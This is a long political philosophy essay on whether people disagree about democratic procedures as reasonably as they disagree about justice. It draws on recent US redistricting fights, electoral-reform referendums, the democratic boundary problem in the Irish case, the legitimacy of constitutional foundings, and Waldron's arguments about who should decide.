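States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Texas redrew its districts early, in the summer of 2025, at President Trump's urging and explicitly to add five Republican seats. California responded with a map meant to add Democratic seats. By September 2026, nine states had new maps, which put about one in ten potential voters nationwide in a different district, according to ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026). If every map worked as intended, Republicans stood to gain up to nine seats overall.

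Politicians on both sides defended these maps as fair. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Indiana's Republican leaders praised their districts as "fair maps" when they adopted them. Four years later, the state's Republican governor asked lawmakers to replace those districts by voting for "fair maps", but the lawmakers refused.

In 2022 a federal judge found that Louisiana's district map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. The state drew one, and a different federal court held that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three, in *Louisiana v. Callais* (29 April 2026). It held that a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

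In the majority's view, minority voters are entitled to whatever chance of electing their candidate results from the state's permissible criteria for drawing districts, which include the pursuit of partisan advantage. Challengers must now show that voting divides along racial lines in a way that party loyalty can't explain. Kagan wrote in dissent that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power" (quoted by the news site NOTUS). The two sides disagree about what minority voters' opportunity to elect a candidate should be equal to, so appealing to political equality doesn't settle their dispute. About a month after the ruling, Louisiana adopted a map designed to give Republicans another seat (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026).

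In the November midterms, the new lines helped Republicans much less than they had hoped. *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats had won 254 House seats and Republicans 162, with 19 still uncalled. In Texas, Republicans gained one redrawn seat near Dallas and lost two of their own in the south. The second imaginary map shows how this can happen. Red wins its three districts by six votes to four, so if two Red voters in each change sides, Red loses all three. A party that spreads its supporters thinly to win more seats risks losing those seats in a bad year. Maps still matter, however. Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports an election lawyer's view that the midterms may have softened the immediate effect of Callais but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

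By early December, the next round of redistricting was under way. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, wanted Congress to ban both partisan and mid-decade redistricting but would not have his party "unilaterally disarm" in the meantime, according to ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026). Maryland voters had just made it legally easier to draw a new map, and Wisconsin's incoming Democratic leaders were seriously considering drawing one. The governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania were not interested for now. Missouri voters rejected a Republican map in a referendum forced by petition, but Republicans could try again in 2027, according to Rosenbaum's *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026).

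Virginia's dispute moved through several levels of procedure, much as the regress objection predicts. In 2020 voters amended the state constitution to move districting from the legislature to a bipartisan commission. The commission deadlocked, so the state's Supreme Court drew the map, which by 2026 had produced a split of six seats to five. The Democratic legislature then proposed another amendment to let it use a map with an expected split of ten to one. The ballot question was whether to "restore fairness", and voters approved it by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393.

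The court voided the result. The constitution requires the legislature to approve an amendment twice, with a general election for the lower house in between, so that voters can consider candidates' positions on it. The legislature first approved this amendment on 31 October 2025, four days before election day. By then about 1.3 million people, about 40 percent of those who voted, had cast early ballots. In *Scott v. McDougle* (2026), Justice Arthur Kelsey held for the majority that the election had begun when early voting did, and that the size of the Yes vote was irrelevant. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Constitutional* (2026), the three dissenting justices argued that both state and federal law define an election in a way that excludes early voting.

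A disagreement about who should represent Virginians became a disagreement about district lines, then about who should draw them, then about how to amend the constitution, and finally about the meaning of "general election". Lawyers could sincerely disagree about that last question too. The justices decided it by a vote of four to three, which left the old map in place.

### Two referendums on voting systems

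British Columbia's Liberals had reason to distrust plurality voting, since they won the most votes in the 1996 provincial election but lost because another party won more seats. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with about 58 percent of the vote. Their leader, Gordon Campbell, had promised to let citizens review the system, and in 2004 an assembly of 160 people, chosen largely by lot, spent most of a year on the question. It voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats, so that each party's share of seats is closer to its share of the vote.

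The province voted on the proposal in May 2005. About 57.7 percent voted yes, and Yes won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. The proposal failed because the law required 60 percent of the whole vote, as well as a majority in at least 48 districts.

Politicians elected by plurality, not the assembly or the voters, set the 60 percent threshold for replacing plurality. Campbell's government proposed it, and the provincial legislature enacted it in the Electoral Reform Referendum Act of 2004, an ordinary statute that needed only a majority of the members voting. The legislature's authority came from Canada's constitution, which lets a province amend most of its own constitution by ordinary law. The members could have changed the voting system without a referendum, as their predecessors had done in the early 1950s, when they introduced a ranked ballot and soon dropped it.

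A reasonable argument for the higher threshold is that a voting system governs every later election, so perhaps a bare majority should not be enough to change it. But a 60 percent rule makes one No vote count as much as one and a half Yes votes, and it protects an existing system that had never had to win 60 percent itself. The province kept the rule for a second referendum in 2009, when only about 39 percent voted for change, but required a simple majority for a third in 2018, when reform lost again.

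New Zealand had used a lower threshold than British Columbia. Voters there strongly favoured change in an advisory referendum in 1992, and in the binding referendum of 1993 about 53.9 percent chose mixed-member proportional representation, in which a party's share of the vote largely determines its share of seats. That was enough to pass, and British Columbia's 57.7 percent, which failed, would also have passed under New Zealand's rule.

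The New Zealand threshold also came from Parliament. A 1956 law required either three-quarters of the members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum to change certain electoral rules. But the requirement did not cover its own repeal, so an ordinary majority in Parliament could lawfully have repealed it. In both places, then, the threshold's authority traces back to a legislature elected under the system in dispute.

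### Fairness or partisan gain?

If people favored a voting rule only because it helped their party, their disagreement would not count as reasonable, and these disputes would do little to support the premise of Parity.

Most Americans favour fair districts when asked in the abstract. In a YouGov survey during the Texas dispute, 76 percent called gerrymandering unfair and 67 percent wanted their own state's districts to favour neither party. Only 24 percent would support gerrymandering to counter Texas, and 19 percent to counter California. Hood (2026) found that 58.2 percent of respondents wanted a non-partisan commission to draw the lines, 8.9 percent wanted the legislature's majority party to do it, and the rest were unsure.

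These principles weaken when people have something to lose. Support for Democratic retaliation rose after Texas legislators passed their map, according to YouGov's *After Texas legislators passed redistricting bill, support rises for Democratic counter-gerrymandering*. Good Authority's *Americans hate gerrymandering — except when they don’t* describes research which found that the people most satisfied with redistricting were those whose own party had drawn the map, ahead of those with an independent commission. It also cites Devin McCarthy's contrary finding that majorities prefer a fair map to one rigged for their side.

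An experiment in *Party Over Principles* suggests that people consider more than party advantage. In the control group, 51 percent chose a proposed new map. The share was 22 percent when the treatment concerned partisan power, 21 percent when it concerned individual representation, and 18 percent when it combined the two.

Even when people are sincere, their party may still affect how they see the facts. YouGov's *Most Americans say partisan gerrymandering should not be allowed* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which Democrats and Republicans were each about three times as likely to say their state's districts unfairly favoured the other party as to say the districts favoured their own. Some of these complaints could be accurate, since a Democrat in Texas and a Republican in California may both be right. But when two people in the same state make opposite complaints about its map, at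 least one is mistaken, perhaps in good faith.

European studies give more support to the idea that people have principles about electoral systems. Plescia, Blais and Högström's *Voters dislike disproportionality in electoral systems* reports a survey experiment in Austria, Britain, Ireland and Sweden. Even supporters of large parties disliked disproportional results, which usually benefit those parties. In an experiment for *Electoral system preferences of citizens compared*, people in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain chose between systems that differed in several features at once. They also preferred proportional systems, and this preference was largely stable across groups of citizens.

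Blais and colleagues (2021) asked 15,414 people in 15 West European countries to rate imaginary election results that gave each party's votes and seats and the make-up of the government. They reported in *What Kind of Electoral Outcome do People Think is Good for Democracy?* that respondents paid more attention to the government than to parliament, and wanted a majority government with few parties and wide popular support. Proportional systems tend to produce more parties and more coalitions, so it may be impossible to have both this kind of government and proportionality. People with no stake in the outcome would still have to decide which mattered more, and they could disagree without being confused.

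The evidence gives a proceduralist some grounds for setting aside part of the disagreement about procedures as self-interested. But if she set all of it aside on those grounds, she would have to do the same with disagreement about justice. Rich people have an interest in opposing a wealth tax, for example, but that doesn't make every argument against the tax a pretext. The surveys also suggest that people can reasonably defend a narrower range of maps than politicians draw, since large majorities reject lines designed to help a party. That would rule out the second imaginary map if someone drew it to help Red. The first and third would remain, and the choice between them decides two of the five seats.

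## Can a democracy decide who belongs to it and adopt its own constitution?

The people of Virginia argued about districts, commissions and the meaning of an election, but they knew who the state's voters were and already had a constitution. In other disputes, people may disagree about who belongs to the electorate, and a vote on that question needs an electorate. Or they may want to adopt their first constitution by a fair vote, which needs rules that nobody yet has the authority to make.

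### Who should vote on a united Ireland?

Suppose a referendum is held on whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that Northern Ireland has 1 million voters, of whom 45 percent want unity, and that the Republic has 3 million, of whom 65 percent do. If only Northern Ireland votes, unity loses. If the whole island votes, it wins with 60 percent. If the whole United Kingdom votes, and Great Britain has 45 million voters, then fewer than one voter in forty lives in Northern Ireland, and voters in Britain will decide the result. Each of these referendums gives every voter one vote and follows the majority, so the fairness of majority rule doesn't help us choose between them.

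The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* to show that sincere democrats can disagree about who should vote. An old-style unionist would want the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist thinks the border is arbitrary and sees a vote inside it as a kind of international gerrymandering. Yet both may believe that a fair solution requires a referendum. In 1998 Northern Ireland and the Republic each held a referendum on the Good Friday Agreement, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An estimated 96 percent of Catholics supported the agreement, but only 52 percent of Protestants did.

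A preliminary referendum on who should vote would not help, because somebody would have to choose its electorate too. If the whole island voted, the Republic's voters would again outnumber Northern Ireland's by three to one, and a unionist would object for the same reason as before. The problem of who should belong to a democratic electorate, and who is entitled to decide that, is called the boundary problem.

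The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the problem of who belongs to the people. Frederick Whelan addressed it in a 1983 paper. According to Arrhenius, Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries, because democracy is a method for a group to make decisions, and the group must exist before it can use the method. He hoped that admitting this would lead people to moderate their claims that democracy is the only foundation of legitimate government. Dahl also doubted that democratic ideas could give a definite answer.

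In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that if democratic theory sets no standard for who belongs to the electorate, then no way of composing one can violate democratic principles. Dahl himself had found that hard to accept. He imagined the members of the Soviet Politburo voting fairly among themselves and ruling everyone else. If a people may define itself however it likes, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter had allowed, then the Politburo is the people and the Soviet Union is a democracy. Goodin inferred that democratic theory must contain some standard for composing the electorate.

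### Does the electorate have to come from a vote?

*The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson 2021) argues that a decision can be democratic even if earlier democratic decisions did not produce all the rules for making it, including the rule about who may vote. Part of the difficulty, on this view, comes from assuming otherwise. In the paper's example, a monarch guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue about some matter just before he has to give up power. The people deliberate and then vote unanimously. Their decision seems democratic even though nobody voted on the monarch's rules, and even if the people would have rejected those rules. Similarly, a king's decree is still a king's decree even if his subjects adopted the monarchy by a vote.

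They also argue that if democracy required an endless series of earlier votes, no decision would ever be democratic, and nobody could have a duty to decide anything democratically. Since we do sometimes have this duty, democracy cannot require such a series. A determined sceptic will say this begs the question, but most people who worry about the boundary problem believe in the duty too.

This seems right about what makes a decision democratic. But the regress argument is about legitimacy, and a unanimous vote is an easy case because it leaves no loser to complain. Suppose the monarch had drawn a border across the island before he left, and the people on one side had voted against unity by 55 percent to 45. A nationalist could agree that the vote was democratic and still ask why those particular people should decide. He is owed a reason, though it need not be that an earlier vote chose them.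 Philosophers have mostly looked for the reason in whom the decision affects, whom the law binds, or what the members of a nation or state have in common.

### Everyone the decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, people should have influence over a decision if it affects their interests. Arrhenius supports the principle with an imaginary referendum in the United States on where to test nuclear weapons. Tests in Nevada will harm Americans with fallout, while tests near the southern border will send the fallout to Mexicans on the wind. Most Americans vote for the border. The Mexicans who will suffer had no say, even though every American citizen had an equal vote. In a real case, Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. The whole city was within 40 kilometres of the plant, but Danes had hardly any democratic influence over its location. Designers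 who use one country's law as the source of an AI's values face a similar question about the people to whom that country gives no vote.

The main objection is that having something at stake doesn't always entitle a person to a vote. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of job applicants. The selection committee should consider them impartially, and it couldn't do that if they were members.

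Arrhenius replies that people can have influence without having a vote. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is strong enough to give her a veto, and the suitors may still try to influence her with flowers and poems. This saves the principle, but we can't apply it until we have decided which interests count and how much influence each deserves. Arrhenius accepts that the principle needs a theory that settles these questions and doesn't claim to have one.

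The Irish case shows how much would depend on the theory. Unity would presumably affect people in Northern Ireland more than people in the Republic, so perhaps northern votes should count for more. In the imaginary referendum, Northern Ireland votes against unity by a margin of 100,000, and the Republic votes for it by a margin of 900,000. Unity wins if a northern vote is worth less than nine southern votes and loses if it is worth more. Reasonable people could defend weights both above and below nine.

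Miller had earlier objected that the principle is circular. Suppose a group, X, must choose between two policies. Under the first, X gains 10 units and another group, Y, loses 10. Under the second, X gains 5 and Y is unaffected. Miller thought we would have to know which policy would win before we could say whether it affected Y. Arrhenius answers that Y has 10 units at stake in the choice, whichever policy wins, and should therefore have influence over it. That answer works once the options are fixed, but whoever fixes them also determines who has a stake, and almost anyone might have had a stake in some proposal that never reached the agenda. Goodin concluded from this reasoning that virtually everyone in the world should be able to vote on everything. Arrhenius would count only the people with something at stake in the actual choice, or else adjust people's influence to the probability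 that they have a stake in it.

Whelan's own objection was that somebody must first decide whom a decision affects. If the people affected should make that decision too, we face "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". Arrhenius thinks this begs the question. He argues that we find out whom a policy affects by developing a theory of interests and studying the policy's consequences, just as utilitarians don't vote on what well-being is. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) had also argued that the regress would end anyway once it included everybody. He later withdrew this claim because nothing guarantees that each step will include more people than the last. He also came to accept that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being affected, and that one might settle the question for all future decisions with a single vote. That vote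 should ideally include everyone, which he admits is impossible in practice.

The comparison with utilitarianism shows that the truth of the all-affected principle doesn't depend on a vote, but not how to apply the principle when people disagree. A utilitarian acting alone can rely on her own theory of well-being, but a referendum can have only one list of voters. If a unionist and a nationalist have different theories of interests, somebody has to decide which theory officials use to draw up the list. A nationalist who challenged the old electorate can now challenge whoever judges who is affected.

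Another regress critics might find in the principle is harmless. Suppose three people must choose between option A, which is one unit better for each of the first two, and option B, which is one unit better for the third. The second and third people will vote on opposite sides, so the first has the deciding vote. Her vote affects the other two, so perhaps they should have a say in how she casts it, then in how everyone votes about that, and so on. But Arrhenius points out that the second vote only decides whether A or B wins, so each person has as much at stake as before. Every further vote would have the same electorate with the same influence. By contrast, when people disagree about who should judge what counts as affected, a different judge may produce a different electorate.

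### Everyone subject to the law

A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone subject to the decision, which usually means everyone who has to obey the resulting law. Miller finds this more plausible because the law shapes people's lives by opening some options and closing others. Having a say in it gives them some protection against domination. Under this principle, it was wrong to exclude women from the vote, and rejected suitors don't get a say in anyone's marriage.

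Critics reply that it also extends much further than it seems to. Arrhenius observes that anyone could be prosecuted in South Africa if she went there and broke the law, so in one sense everybody is subject to South African law. Goodin made a similar point about American laws against terrorism and drug trafficking, some of which apply to conduct anywhere. Miller answers that a merely hypothetical threat of punishment doesn't shape a person's life in the way that matters. This seems a fair answer, since few people outside the United States have taken its drug laws into account when deciding how to live.

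Miller also objects, more seriously, that the principle presupposes where the laws apply. People in Northern Ireland now live under the laws of the United Kingdom. If we start from that fact, the principle implies that the whole United Kingdom should vote. After unity they would live under the same laws as people in Dublin, and if we start from there, it implies that the whole island should vote. We can't use the principle to choose between these electorates, because the referendum is meant to decide which state's laws should apply.

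### People who share a state or a nation

The simplest answer is to accept existing states and let their citizens or residents vote. Arrhenius objects that this gives no guidance when people disagree about the border, which is when they most need it. This answer also implies that nothing was wrong with the American referendum on nuclear tests.

If a nation should instead decide for itself, somebody has to say who belongs to it. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that a national culture cannot fix its own boundaries before politics begins. In Ireland, for example, unionists and nationalists disagree about whether Ulster's unionists belong to the Irish nation, the British nation or a people of their own, and a century of living on different sides of a border has presumably affected what people think.

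Miller tries to avoid this by asking together where a body's decisions apply, who may take part in them, and which issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection but not about health services, and few people think this makes it undemocratic. He favours whatever units are likely to promote political equality and solidarity among their members, which will often, but not always, be existing states. His approach has the practical advantage of suggesting remedies besides moving the border. For example, a body representing both parts of Ireland could decide some issues that concern the whole island, which might make the border's location matter less. But a nationalist will point to solidarity across the island and a unionist to solidarity across the United Kingdom, and they will disagree about which is stronger or more important.

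Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson also look to the values behind democracy. If democracy is valuable because it gives people influence over what affects them, then the people affected should vote. Niko Kolodny thinks democracy is valuable because it helps people who live together relate as equals, in which case the electorate should consist of people who share a social life. If the point of democracy is to make governing elites take turns, as in a theory like Schumpeter's, then the right electorate is the one that best keeps them taking turns. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson conclude that the problem has a solution, but one that varies with the theory. They are right, but people who have to hold a referendum together may accept different theories of democracy, and then they will still disagree about the electorate.

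### Valentini's different question

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini treats democracy as a family of institutions, with universal suffrage, free elections and roughly majoritarian voting. She thinks that when these institutions are justified, it is because they serve other values, such as equality, peace, stability and respect for rights. Philosophers usually ask who must have a say for a decision to count as democratic, as if democracy were an ultimate value. Valentini thinks they should instead ask which distribution of power is justified in the circumstances, and that the answer will not always be a democratic one.

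Valentini separates the question of who should decide from the questions of how they should decide and what they should choose. A university may let a whole department vote on whom to hire, or leave the choice to a committee, with or without outside experts. The best option depends on such things as how divided the department is. The all-affected principle is more useful for the question of how to decide, since a committee should often consider the interests of people who have no vote on it. She finds exceptions even to this use of the principle, and concludes that no single principle can settle who should decide in every case.

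Her experience in 2016 provides a test. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, because she could leave Britain, as she later did, but could not escape the effects of an American presidency. Yet being excluded from the British referendum troubled her considerably more. She explains the difference partly by feasibility, since Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while the United States could not have organised an election for the world. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep the rights of an EU citizen, and Britain was now changing the terms without giving her a vote. She admits that someone could reply that the terms had always included Britain's right to leave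 the Union.

Valentini's approach removes one source of the regress, because she doesn't require the choice of an electorate to be democratic. But it also gives people more values to weigh, and so more to disagree about. In Ireland, both sides can appeal to equality, stability and the expectations people have built their lives on. These are better questions to argue about than whether an electorate is democratic enough, but somebody still has to weigh the answers and decide who may vote.

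### Unjust exclusions

Some theorists welcome the conclusion that the problem has no solution. If no electorate can be fully legitimate, they say, people whom a state excludes can always challenge its boundaries. But Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019), in *The Demos and Its Critics*, argue that accepting the paradox makes it harder to criticise common ideas about who may take part.

Switzerland's referendums on women's suffrage give us a good reason to think that some electorates are more legitimate than others. In 1959 Swiss men voted against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour. A critic of the first referendum wants to say that the electorate was wrongly composed because it left out half of the adults who had to live under the result. She can't say this if every possible electorate is equally illegitimate, because then an electorate that included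 women would have been no better. To criticise the exclusion as unjust, she needs a standard for comparing electorates.

She doesn't need a complete standard, though. The exclusion of Swiss women fails whether the test is who is affected, who is subject to the law or who belongs to the nation. People disagreed about it in 1959, but it is doubtful that the disagreement was reasonable, so the parity claim is too strong if it covers all electorates. It is much more plausible in the Irish case, where each side can offer a serious argument for its preferred electorate and the principles support different electorates.

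### Rules for the first vote

Even a people that agrees about its membership may have trouble adopting a constitution. In *The Logic of Legitimacy*, Zurn (2010) reconstructs two versions of this difficulty from the American legal theorists Randy Barnett and Frank Michelman. Each raises it while developing his own theory of how a constitution can be legitimate.

Barnett's version of the argument addresses the view that a state may coerce its citizens because they have consented to its authority. A state that tells people to accept its laws or leave is already claiming the authority that their consent is supposed to give it. Zurn extends the argument to the founding of a state. Founders who tell each person to join their agreement or emigrate need a right to do so, and nobody can have given them that right before there is a constitution.

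Michelman's version concerns voting and is closer to the regress of procedures. Suppose a constitution is legitimate only if the people adopt it democratically. They will need a convention or a referendum, with rules about who may take part, who sets the agenda and how to count the votes. Bad rules could shut some people out, so a consistent democrat will want the people to approve the rules democratically. But that vote will need rules as well, and so on.

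The regress problem would arise even if founders broke no existing rules, but actual founders have broken them. In 1787 the United States already had a constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to any change. The delegates in Philadelphia ignored this requirement and wrote into the new Constitution that ratification by nine of the thirteen states would be enough. James Madison admitted the irregularity, but argued that a single state should not be able to block the change and that opponents had hardly pressed the objection. Zurn observes that neither point answers the charge that the procedure was illegal.

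The founders also gave slaves no part in the decision. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the slaves when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which increased the power of slaveholding states, and it protected the international slave trade for twenty years. If legitimacy must derive from the founding, later reforms can't repair this. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, but its supporters passed it through the same Constitution's amendment procedure. Some scholars think they also broke the rules of that procedure, though others dispute this.

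The German Basic Law of 1949 had good contents but a doubtful origin. Germans wrote most of it and the state parliaments approved it, but the occupying powers could have vetoed it, and voters never ratified it in a referendum. By the time Zurn wrote, West Germany and then the reunited country had lived under it successfully for about sixty years. It would be strange to say that none of the governments formed under it had been legitimate. A referendum would not have removed every doubt either. Iraqis ratified their constitution by popular vote in October 2005, but the rules for the vote had come from the American-led occupation.

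### Legitimacy by degrees

Barnett escapes the paradox by appealing to natural rights, which he thinks a government can protect legitimately without anyone's consent. Michelman appeals to principles that the members of a society grow to share, perhaps over generations. Zurn thinks that neither appeal stops the regress, because people also disagree about rights and principles. He thinks Barnett and Michelman save their theories by treating legitimacy as a matter of degree.

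Zurn contrasts this with legal validity. A statute is either valid or not, and it becomes valid at a definite moment, when the legislature completes the required steps. A lawyer checks its validity by looking back at how the legislature passed it. Zurn calls this a threshold, and thinks the paradoxes arise when people expect a whole political system to pass one at its founding.

Thresholds have odd results even for a theory about rights. Suppose a government is legitimate as long as no more than 5 percent of the criminal convictions in a year are unjust. A single DNA test that cleared one more prisoner could raise the figure above 5 percent, and citizens would go from having a full duty to obey to having none.

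Zurn prefers to think of legitimacy as an ideal, like a person's moral autonomy. People can be more or less autonomous, and they show it in how they live over the years rather than in any single act. Judging how autonomous someone is takes more than a list of conditions, and nobody is ever perfectly autonomous. If legitimacy is similar, the founders of a state can approach it in stages. They might first agree to form a community, then agree on a way of making decisions, and then use it to create offices and write a constitution. Votes and rules still depend on each other, but each stage can leave the founders with somewhat better rules and somewhat wider consent, and they can use each to improve the other at the next stage.

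On its own, this would be too lenient, because a despot's defender could say that the despot's government was also approaching the ideal, only from further away. Zurn therefore adds a condition from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described a democratic constitution as a project that corrects itself through learning. To judge a political system, we should look for evidence that it has corrected its faults in the past, that its present institutions allow it to do so, and that it is likely to keep correcting them.

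Habermas also thought that later generations must be able to see themselves as continuing the founders' project. Zurn drops this requirement. An American today might well deny that she shares a project with people who excluded so many others from citizenship. One can judge that India became a democracy without believing that its British rulers meant to create one. South Africa moved from apartheid to democracy by largely peaceful and legal means, although the old regime had not been democratic. According to Zurn, a system's origins matter only because of what they led to.

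His judgments can therefore depend on when they are made. An observer of the United States in 1792 would have had good reason for pessimism, and even better reason in 1857, when the Supreme Court decided the *Dred Scott* case in favour of slavery. The later abolition of slavery was evidence that the country could learn. Russia's 1996 elections might have justified some optimism, but the elections of 2007 and 2008 showed it to be mistaken. Zurn claims only to have "rendered" the paradoxes "benign", not to have solved them. In terms of the regress argument, he denies Completion, because he thinks a procedure can have some legitimacy even if the procedures behind it were defective or missing.

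Treating legitimacy as a matter of degree isn't enough to get this result. Suppose the American founding gets 40 points out of 100 for legitimacy, and a procedure can never pass on more legitimacy than it has. Then the Thirteenth Amendment gets at most 40 points, and so does everything that follows from it. Later correction can raise the score only if legitimacy also comes from something other than the earlier procedure, such as the fairness of the reformed institutions. But if we accept such a source, we could keep the threshold and say that a country becomes legitimate when its institutions are fair enough, however it acquired them. Zurn's claim that origins matter only for their effects therefore does more to stop the regress than his claim about degrees. By denying that legitimacy must come from an earlier legitimate procedure, he rejects Referral as well as Completion.

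### Who judges improvement?

If later correction can make a constitution more legitimate, somebody has to judge which changes are corrections. Zurn doesn't say who, and he deliberately leaves the standard open. He regards it as an advantage that people with any theory of legitimacy can use his account, since a political system can learn to respect natural rights or to include more people in public debate. But they may use it to reach opposite verdicts. A libertarian such as Barnett may see a century of rising taxes and regulation as decline, while a social democrat sees it as progress. Both can cite the historical record, but they disagree about which changes are improvements.

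Zurn could answer that judgments sometimes converge. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools was controversial at first, but almost everyone now accepts it. But he acknowledges that Americans still disagree about whether equal protection allows schools to consider race in order to integrate. The justices divided over a similar question in *Callais*, the case about Louisiana's districts.

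Convergence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a constitution helps to form the people who later judge it. Michelman relied on this when he hoped that citizens would grow to accept the constitution's principles, but people who grow up under a bad constitution may come to approve of it too. Acceptance seems to be stronger evidence when people whom a constitution once excluded gain the power to change it and choose to keep its main institutions. Even then, they may have no better option, and some of them may disagree.

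People can also reasonably disagree about how much legitimacy is enough. Zurn often asks whether a system has come "sufficiently" close to the ideal, and it is hard to see how he could avoid the word. A citizen may have a stronger or weaker reason to obey, depending on how legitimate her government is, but a police officer must either enforce an order or not, so in practice somebody has to set a threshold.

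These problems are least troubling where a change is clearly an improvement. Former slaves and women already lived under American law when they gained the vote, so including them brought the country closer to almost any democratic ideal. In the Irish dispute, no change is so clearly an improvement. An all-Ireland electorate would include more people than Northern Ireland's, but the United Kingdom's would include more still, and a nationalist doesn't think its size makes it fairer. If Ireland united after a vote of the whole island, nationalists could call the result the late correction of an unjust border, while unionists could call it a new injustice for later generations to correct.

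## If procedures are disputed too, why not act on one's own view of justice?

The disputes over district lines, referendum thresholds and the Irish border support at least part of the parity claim, that people disagree about procedures as deeply and as reasonably as they disagree about justice. Someone with firm views about justice may conclude that she can act on them without following a procedure. Suppose a finance minister believes that justice requires the 2 percent tax on large fortunes, and she has the power to order officials to collect it. A proceduralist tells her to put the tax to a vote, because people reasonably disagree about it. She can reply that it is arbitrary to let a proceduralist impose a disputed voting rule but not let a minister impose a disputed view of the tax.

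The minister's charge depends on parity and on a second assumption, that views about procedures and views about justice are alike in every way that matters, so anyone who may act on a disputed view of one may act on a disputed view of the other. Waldron disputes only the second assumption.

### Waldron's reply

Waldron points out that a society has to design a decision procedure whether or not its members agree on what it should be. By ordering the tax, the minister has adopted a procedure in which ministers settle tax policy by decree. Next year a minister with the opposite convictions could use it to abolish the tax. If the first minister objects to that, she needs a view about who should decide as well as about what is just. Waldron thinks a political theory with no view about who should decide is seriously incomplete.

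He next argues that some important reasons, such as fairness, voice and participation, arise only because people disagree. If all hundred legislators wanted the tax, it would hardly matter how much weight each opinion had, since every way of counting would give the same result. But when 46 of them oppose it, a minister who decides alone treats their judgment as not worth counting. Legislators who support the tax could object to this too, because she has also bypassed them, so the objection isn't to the tax itself.

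Waldron thinks Dworkin underrated this complaint. Dworkin wrote of the "participatory consequences" of a political process, such as reassuring citizens that others regard them as equal members. This sounds to Waldron like a headmaster listing the advantages of a school council. A citizen shut out of a decision that binds her thinks others have violated her right to a say, which is more serious than missing a benefit.

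Finally, he denies that disagreement about fairness and voice is a good reason to set them aside. The minister wants to stop arguing about procedures because there is no agreed answer, and to turn to whether the tax is just. But people disagree about that too, so if disagreement were a good reason to drop a subject, she would also have to drop justice.

The minister might object that a vote would require her to act against her conscience. The philosopher Richard Wollheim saw a paradox here. A citizen who votes against a policy and loses seems to believe both that the country should not adopt it and that the country should, because the majority chose it. Waldron answers that this problem is not unique to democracy. It arises for anyone who has one view about what should be done and another about who should decide, such as a royalist who thinks the king has chosen badly. The minister can escape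 the paradox only by having no view about who should decide.

In *Disagreement and Response*, Waldron restates the reply and describes the circumstances of politics, in which people disagree but still want a common decision, as a Battle of the Sexes game. Suppose two regions of a country, North and South, must each decide whether to tax large fortunes. North thinks the tax is just, and South thinks it is unjust. If only one region has the tax, the rich move their money to the other, which both regions consider the worst result. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is in North's view, and the second shows the same for South.

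| | South taxes | South does not tax |
|---|---|---|
| North taxes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| North does not tax | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each region acts on its own view of justice, North taxes, South doesn't, and both get 0. Each would do better by going along with the other, so both have good reason to want a common decision, even one they think unjust. But this doesn't favor a vote over other ways of deciding. If North forced the tax on South, South would still get 1 rather than 0. So the need to act together supports accepting the minister's decree as much as accepting the result of an election. The case for the election has to come from fairness and voice, and people disagree about what those require.

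### Must the loser accept the answer?

Waldron's reply shows that the minister can't skip the question of procedure, but not that a disputed answer binds the people who reject it. An opponent of the tax could accept every step of the reply and, after carefully weighing fairness and voice in choosing a procedure, conclude that a tax on a few people should require a two-thirds vote in the legislature. If 54 members then vote for the tax and the government starts to collect it, the reply doesn't show that she was wrong about the two-thirds rule, or that she must pay anyway.

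The philosopher David Enoch, one of the critics Waldron answers in *Disagreement and Response*, traces part of the difficulty to two senses of the word "settle". A procedure can settle a controversy by producing a decision that the government carries out, as the vote of 54 to 46 does. It can also settle a controversy to everyone's satisfaction, so that even the losers agree that the decision was legitimate. Enoch thinks this second requirement is impossibly strong, and suspects that Waldron ends up requiring it because he assumes that legitimacy needs consensus.

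Waldron's 2006 article supports both readings. The first sense fits his claim that people need a settlement as a basis for common action, since nothing could dispose of the issue itself. But his requirement that both sides share a view of the procedure's legitimacy fits the second. If he means only the first sense, the minister's decree is a settlement too, but if he means the second, the regress is a serious problem for him, because parity implies that people won't share such a view.

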